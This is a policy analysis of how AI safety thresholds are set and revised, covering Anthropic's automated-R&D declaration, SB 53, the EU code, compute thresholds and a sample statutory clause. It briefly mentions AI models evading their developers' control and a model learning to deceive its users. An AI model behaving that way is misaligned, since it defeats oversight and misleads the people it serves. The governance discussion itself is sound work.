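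METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and calls it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR then looked at the months up to October 2026, and most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, but called that figure subjective. Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds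 that it could help other developers go faster.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic wrote while preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than anything it had observed in current models.

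The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late. But outsiders cannot check what Anthropic expects. The filing does not identify the future models or estimate how much they will speed up progress, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

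The statement's consequences are also unclear. Anthropic must have an outside body review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. A day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was not above the threshold, so this requirement may not apply until a later model. Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has such a model or "will imminently develop" one, which may now be the case, and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A company can rarely have such evidence about its rivals' unreleased work. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

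### How the law relies on private wording

California's SB 53 requires developers above its computation and revenue thresholds to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies. The law sets no minimum for these thresholds or safeguards, and no official approves the framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois followed California's approach.

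The EU's code of practice gives signatories less freedom. They must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, chiefly in terms of a model's capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached, so a company whose model passes its top tier has to write a new one.

| Document | Who may change the wording | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Publication on or before the day the change takes effect |
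| Framework under California's SB 53 | The developer | Publication with a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Framework under the EU code | The developer | Text to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the change |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The policy requires Anthropic to consult it but does not give it a veto over changes. US agencies must normally invite comments and wait before a change takes effect, but none of the three rules requires companies to do either, and California's 30-day period starts only after the change.

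A company can also dispute what its existing framework means. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model rated High for cybersecurity without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. The state would have to prove that the company violated a framework that the company itself wrote and can clarify afterwards.

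Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic says in its policy that it meets laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU code in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation and says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Keeping the documents separate lets a company experiment with its own policy without rewriting a legal text each time, but the more ambitious promises may be in the document that is harder to enforce.

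### Fifty people and a billion dollars

California's law does fix one number that companies cannot change. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
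- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm figures changed from one bill to the next. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, used "mass casualties" without a number and at least $500 million in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion. SB 53 had nearly the same figures that July, but California's legislators had cut the number of people to 50 by the time they passed the bill in September. New York adopted California's definition in its March 2026 amendments, which lowered its number from 100 to 50.

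The findings that California enacted with the law don't explain either number, but a rough check suggests that the two are at least consistent with each other. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs the cost of a safety rule. At that value, fifty deaths come to $650 million and a hundred to $1.3 billion, which are below and above the law's $1 billion figure for property damage. But this calculation treats a serious injury as a death, and nothing indicates that legislators made it. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not this definition. Since the law doesn't index the billion dollars to inflation, the figure will shrink in real terms, as the threshold for cash reports has.

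Companies use the word "catastrophic" for much larger harms. Anthropic uses it for the most severe ones, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for new weapons refers to consequences like those of COVID-19, which caused about seven million reported deaths, or 140,000 times California's figure. A capability level that a company wrote with a pandemic in mind could therefore miss a model that helps someone kill a hundred people, which is one good reason for a separate legal document.

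### Frozen categories and loosened promises

Capability levels that companies wrote in 2023 could become fixed in law if legislators copied them. GovAI's analysis describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, so company policies can influence law. But these laws adopted the practice of writing levels, not the levels themselves. Little of Anthropic's 2023 wording remains even in its own policy, and almost any replacement would comply with SB 53.

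The list of dangers is less flexible. The EU code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These match the four categories OpenAI chose in December 2023 (weapons, autonomy, cybersecurity and persuasion), although both lists may simply reflect what experts were discussing. OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the Commission published the code. The fixed list was useful here, because signatories must assess manipulation even if their own policies leave it out.

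A drawback of California's list is that it omits AI that accelerates AI research, an ability that Anthropic has spent 2026 trying to define and now expects to have. A company could plausibly argue that SB 53 does not require it to have a level for this ability, and only the Legislature could add such a requirement.

There is more evidence that companies loosen their commitments. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it, and withdrew its general promise to pause soon after finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In each case the company loosened what it must do when a model reaches a level but left the description of the dangerous ability mostly unchanged, so comparing only the thresholds from year to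 year would miss the change.

Some changes have gone in the other direction. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. The blogger thezvi had doubted the value of these reports, but found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one disclosed a good deal that Anthropic could have kept quiet, some of it alarming. Companies have also declared that they reached capability levels without waiting for proof, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in 2025 and with AI research in 2026, and as OpenAI did with its Critical cyber level.

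These declarations are evidence that companies do not always adjust a level to avoid crossing it. They are weaker evidence about what happens after a company crosses one, because crossing has not yet forced any of the three companies to stop training a model. The strictest current consequence is OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI can rewrite that rule.

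## Ways of keeping a threshold revisable

Anthropic could revise its policy five times in 2026 because its own board approves the text. Legislatures work more slowly, so drafters look for ways to let a legal threshold change without a new statute. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen examined 32 US environmental, health and safety programmes and found only five that practised "planned adaptation", which means revising rules as knowledge improves and also taking steps to produce that knowledge.

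| Design | Who must act for the line to move | If nobody acts | How companies or officials can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power to amend | An agency | The number stays | Lobbying the agency or keeping it short of staff |
| Compulsory review | The reviewer, then whoever can amend | The number stays | Repeating the old number without reasons |
| Indexation | Nobody | The number moves by formula | Fighting over the choice of index |
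| Line relative to the frontier | Whoever ranks the models | The line follows the leaders | Hiding or timing the strongest models |
| Sunset clause | The legislature | The whole rule ends | Blocking renewal |
| Rebuttable presumption | The company | The company stays covered | Wearing officials down with legal argument |
| Combined criteria | Whoever can amend each one | Each criterion drifts separately | Staying below the easiest one |
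| Scope set by the firm | The legislature or an agency | Growing firms cross the line | Moving spending to partners |

### Delegated power and its legal limits

A legislature can set the first threshold and let an agency replace it. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act does this, and so did California's SB 53 until legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the number. Agencies often leave such powers unused, as the Federal Reserve did with the $50 billion threshold for banks. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes one reason, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Over the decades, courts, Congress and presidents have required so many analyses that officials draft each rule to withstand the lawsuit they expect, and avoid rules they can do without. As a partial remedy, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law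 & AI, suggests that Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into force before taking public comments.

American courts let Congress delegate decisions to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case about a customs duty that the President could raise or lower to offset differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors. The Supreme Court has rarely found a principle too vague. In 2001 it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In 2025 it voted six to three to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's power to set the charge that pays for rural telephone and internet service.

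*Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but the majority accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A clause that lets a named official change a specific number is therefore much safer than general wording from which an agency must infer that power, as the EPA tried to do with the Clean Air Act's tonnages. Judges would still enforce the clause's limits, so an agency with power to update a computation figure would probably lose in court if it substituted a revenue test.

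A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the Secretary of Energy propose a replacement for the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the replacement would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Such a resolution must pass both houses and go to the President, so the threshold would be about as hard to change as any other part of a statute.

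In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits the Commission's power to revise thresholds. A law may let the Commission supplement or amend only its "non-essential elements", and it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power or block a particular act. The EU's Court of Justice treats political choices as essential, so they stay with the legislators. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can raise the training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, but it could hardly replace systemic risk with company size as the basis of the regime. The Act grants this power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

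### Compulsory reviews and the meaning of broadband

A review duty requires officials to reconsider a threshold on a schedule, but not to change it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure. All the agencies said that periodic reviews had improved rules at least some of the time, most often where the science or technology was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every five years". The finding about improvement is less reliable than the one about intervals because the agencies were judging their own work.

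The limit on fine particles in the air is the best-known of McCray, Oye and Petersen's five cases. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review it every five years with advice from outside scientists, and Congress funded a large research programme after the EPA set the first limit in 1997. The agency cut the annual limit from an average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. It also missed deadlines, and health and environmental groups sued to enforce them.

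The Federal Communications Commission regularly reviewed its definition of broadband but faced no comparable pressure. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required it to inquire regularly whether advanced services were reaching all Americans at a reasonable pace, and in 2008 Congress made the inquiry yearly. To answer, the Commission had to decide what speed counted as broadband.

| Year | Download speed | Upload speed | Increase in download speed |
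|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 200 kilobits per second | 200 kilobits per second | – |
| 2010 | 4 megabits | 1 megabit | 20-fold |
| 2015 | 25 megabits | 3 megabits | 6.25-fold |
| 2024 | 100 megabits | 20 megabits | 4-fold |

The Federal Communications Commission set its broadband threshold at 200 kilobits per second because at that speed a web page would change about as fast as a reader turns the pages of a book. It was still using that figure in 2009, four years after YouTube was founded. The later changes came five and nine years apart, although the Commission's broadband reports were due every year.

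The Commission had reasons not to raise the threshold. A higher speed made the country's progress, and the Commission's own record, look worse. When it raised the threshold to 25 megabits per second in January 2015, 55 million Americans, or 17 percent of the population, counted as having no access to broadband. The law also requires the Commission to take immediate action if it finds that progress is too slow, and internet providers have reason to resist such action. The commissioners split three to two along party lines in both 2010 and 2015.

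The Commission's definition of broadband rose 500-fold in 25 years. The computation used in the largest AI training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, so it rises by the same factor in just over four years. If a regulator updated a computation threshold only as often as the Commission updated its broadband definition, the largest runs would grow by a factor of millions before the first update.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a better review clause than the broadband law because officials would have to publish their reasons. But the bill doesn't say what happens if the Under Secretary of Commerce misses the review, so the 10^26 threshold would stay in force. Someone affected could ask a court to order a decision, but the court would not set the threshold.

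### Numbers that move by themselves

Indexation removes the need for a decision, as the yearly adjustment of US merger thresholds shows. For AI, the most direct proposal is to measure "effective compute", which counts a training operation as worth more when better methods get more out of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that improved algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of computation every nine months. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations with 2023 methods would then be, after t months,

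10^26 ÷ 2^(t/9)

After three years, or four doublings, a run of only 6.25 × 10^24 operations would cross it.

Indexing a compute threshold to algorithmic efficiency is difficult because there is no agreed way to calculate that efficiency. Statisticians already calculate consumer prices and gross national product for other purposes, but a figure for algorithmic efficiency depends on which measure of performance the calculation starts from, and companies keep much of the data secret. An official who chose the measure would be making the decision that the legislature thought it had made automatic. Effective compute also leaves out better defences, which could justify a higher threshold.

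A threshold defined relative to the frontier needs no efficiency index. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Someone still has to maintain the ranking, and its benchmarks become outdated. A company could also influence the threshold by holding back its strongest model, which would keep rivals' weaker models within a year of the public state of the art.

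Brundage and colleagues warn that if progress on benchmarks slowed, very few systems would be in scope, and if it sped up, many would be. If a company were eight months behind the leader and everyone's progress halved, the same gap in ability would take sixteen months to close, and the company would drop out of the category even though its models were no less capable. Brundage and colleagues accept these problems for research and policy discussion because the definition is based on what systems can do. For any binding rule, they advise a threshold that can be changed.

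Japan's Top Runner programme for energy efficiency has used a moving threshold since 1999. Officials take the most efficient product on the market, such as the best refrigerator of a given size, as the basis for a standard that every manufacturer's average must meet some years later. The programme shows that a regulator can base a threshold on the leading products, but this may be harder with AI. Officials can buy a refrigerator and test it, but they may not have access to a model that a company uses only internally.

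### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes one that would end its transparency section three years after enactment. The Commerce Department's power to write regulations under that section would expire on the same day, as would the legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would enforce much of the regime. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), the audit requirements and the block on state laws about developing models would also end after three years.

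The timetable would give Congress little evidence for deciding on a renewal. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish their risk plans. The Center's first recommendations for updating the definition of a frontier model would be due the same day, before the Center had seen how the plans worked. Congress would get one more report a year later, before the last year of the duties began. The draft also tells the Center to recommend changes to the definitions "in this section", but the definitions are in a different section, which has no end date. A renewal could therefore extend the duties and leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

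Sunset clauses often lead to a gap or a routine extension instead of a review. The same draft would renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. That law expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed for six weeks because its extension was caught in a federal budget dispute. The Export Administration Act, the main statute behind the computer export controls, lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

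Short sunsets suit individual orders better than whole regimes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. An official who wanted to keep a restriction would therefore have to keep producing evidence for it. The June draft included a sunset for the bill itself, but the summary mentions none.

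### Presumptions and combined tests

A rebuttable presumption keeps the threshold fixed but lets a company argue that it shouldn't be covered. In February 2024 the Commission accepted Apple's case for iMessage and Microsoft's for Bing under the EU's Digital Markets Act. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption and lost in court that July. A company that does nothing stays covered, which is a safe default for a rule about danger. But each successful rebuttal helps only the company that made it. Rebuttals also correct only wrongful coverage, since no company will report a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The EU's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch those.

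Drafters can combine criteria with "and" or with "or", and the choice affects how well the rule works over time. If a rule applies only when a model exceeds 10^26 operations and its developer has $500 million in revenue, a company can avoid it by staying below either threshold. If meeting either one is enough, a company has to stay below both, but an outdated number in one test can bring in firms that the other would exclude. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "or" rule, with one trigger for general ability and others for specific dangers.

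The most detailed American attempt at a threshold aimed at a single danger was in President Biden's executive order, which set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials would have had trouble checking how much of a model's training data was biological. A developer whose data were 55 percent DNA and protein sequences could have added enough ordinary text to bring that share below half, so that only the general threshold, a thousand times higher, applied.

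### Scope set by the firm

The companies that can afford the largest training runs change more slowly than the training runs themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, therefore propose applying AI safety rules to companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expected five to ten American firms to be working at the frontier. US law already regulates banks and insurers largely in this way, because financial products change quickly and a bank's failures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

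Part of their case is that computation is becoming harder to define. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, and the law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a new model below the threshold, the law would have to specify whether the new model is treated like the first. States with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently, which would undo much of the benefit of sharing a number.

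Company-wide rules could also cover dangers that no single model creates. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that watch for misuse. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crossed a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months and probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

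They expect a spending threshold to need changing much less often than a computation threshold. This is probably right, because the number of companies at the frontier has grown far more slowly than the number of large models. Legislators would still have to revise it, however. Congress's $50 billion threshold for banks also applied to firms, and within eight years banks had bunched below it and Congress had raised it to $250 billion. A billion dollars will buy less each year, and a company can move research to a partner it does not control. The sample wording also requires a judgement about whether research aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human thinking. The threshold's largest gap is that it would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by copying a larger model's abilities.

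The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. Its revenue and spending tiers apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that spent $10 billion on many smaller models would have no obligations under the bill.

### Doing without a technical threshold

Dickinson would have legislators write fewer technology laws. Dickinson argues that fear of the printing press, popular magazines and the elevator produced rules that protected established firms and aged badly. Fraud, negligence and breach of contract are already unlawful whatever tool a person uses. Legislators cannot know in advance which features of a technology will matter, and the largest companies have the most influence over any special rule. Dickinson would allow innovation by default and leave judges to apply general law once somebody has been harmed.

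The article's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it with Cold War hackers in mind and made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to certain computers. In 1996 Congress extended the law to almost any machine connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could then plausibly treat a breach of an office computer policy as a federal offence, until the Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in 2021. The case supports Dickinson's warning about how technology laws age. It gives less support to the proposed remedy, because the trouble came from a broad phrase that federal judges had to interpret and disagreed about for decades.

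Dickinson also mentions Montana's experiment with a general speed rule. From 1995 the state required daytime drivers to go no faster than was reasonable and prudent, without giving a number. In 1998 the state's supreme court threw out the conviction of a man stopped at 85 miles an hour because the rule was too vague for drivers to follow, and the legislature then set a limit of 75. A general standard does not go out of date, but people may be unable to tell whether they are obeying it. Damages awarded after the event also work poorly for catastrophes, since no company could pay for a pandemic. Dickinson's approach therefore suits deceptive advertising much better than biological weapons.

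Regulating uses is the other way to avoid a threshold on models. A rule against discrimination in hiring software does not depend on how the software was trained, so it contains no computation figure that could become outdated, and developers stay free to experiment. This works well for harms that arise in use and that users can check for. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the worst dangers are not of this kind. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users have little chance of noticing, and they may be the ones deceived.

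They also doubt that use-based rules impose a light burden. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Legislators can also leave a list of regulated uses unrevised as easily as a numerical threshold.

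### What easy revision costs

Companies reserve chips months before a large training run, so lowering a threshold during a run would impose duties they had not planned for. Advance notice solves this but makes the threshold less accurate. The largest runs roughly double in size every six months, so a threshold set to track them and announced six months ahead would be too low by about a factor of two when it took effect.

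The FRONTIER Act requires notice for the wrong kind of change. It delays any threshold change for at least 180 days, but it allows only increases, which relieve companies of duties and so don't require six months of preparation. The 1998 export statute made the same mistake with its 180-day wait.

Each revision also invites lobbying. A company near the line can work out what a change is worth to it, while the people the rule protects don't know which model might harm them. The computer export threshold only ever went up, once because of an industry forecast that proved wrong. Indexing the threshold gives lobbyists one fight over the formula instead of one every year or two.

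A threshold that officials can easily change is also easy to remove. President Biden set the first American threshold of 10^26 by executive order, so President Trump could remove it with another. California's threshold is much harder to correct, but removing it would take a vote of the Legislature. Legislators who expect a hostile successor may reasonably prefer a fixed threshold, even if it becomes outdated, to a flexible one.

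### A sample clause, tested over three years

A clause for a computation threshold could meet several of these objections at once. In the version below, "the Office" is whichever agency enforces the law:

1. *Purpose.* The threshold identifies models trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest, so that the Office can evaluate them first.
2. *Number.* From 1 January 2027 the threshold is 10^26 operations.
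3. *Review.* The Office may change the threshold at any time to serve this purpose or to cover models that it finds dangerous. By 31 December each year it must publish the size of the largest training run reported to it, and a decision to keep, raise or lower the threshold, with reasons.
4. *Default.* If the Office publishes no decision by that date, the threshold becomes a tenth of the largest reported run on the next day.
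5. *Notice.* A higher threshold applies at once. A lower one applies only to training runs that begin at least six months after the Office announces it.
6. *Remaining duty.* Developers must still report serious incidents for any model above 10^26 operations.

The legislature would write the default formula, so the Office would only have to do arithmetic, as the Federal Trade Commission does for merger thresholds. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 operations on 1 January 2027, the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, and the Office never publishes a decision.

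| 1 January | Largest run | 10^26 as a share of it | Threshold under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 10% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 2.2% | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 0.5% | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 9.1 × 10^28 | 0.1% | 9.1 × 10^27 |

The default resets the threshold every January to a tenth of the largest training run, and by December the threshold falls to about a fiftieth of the largest run by then. Without the default, a threshold meant for models near the top would cover models a thousand times smaller than the largest. A model that sets a size record would stop being subject to the full regime one and a half to two and a half years later.

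The default's weakness is that companies gain when the Office misses a decision. Each missed decision multiplies the threshold by 4.5, so a company that wanted lighter duties would have a reason to keep the Office underfunded. A default that lowered the threshold would give companies a reason to demand a decision, but it would also send more models to an office that had already failed to do its work. The duty to report incidents limits the damage, since officials would still learn of incidents involving models that the higher threshold no longer covered.

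The notice period has a drawback too, since it delays urgent changes. Suppose the Office finds in March 2029 that a model trained with 10^27 operations, half the threshold at that time, can help a novice make a biological weapon. It lowers the threshold the same day, but the change applies only to runs that begin in September or later. Large runs take two to six months, so developers could start and finish a generation of models before then. The Office would need a separate emergency power, like the 45-day orders in the FRONTIER Act, for the most dangerous of them.

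More efficient training is the hardest test for this clause. If training efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, a run just below the threshold in January 2030 would achieve as much as a run of 1.5 × 10^29 operations using the methods of January 2027. That is almost 150 times the largest run of January 2027, yet its developer would only have to file incident reports unless the Office stepped in. The clause would still do what its first line requires, because much larger models would exist by then. A legislature that cared about what a model can do rather than where it ranks would have to write a different first line and replace the default formula, which would otherwise move the threshold in the wrong direction.
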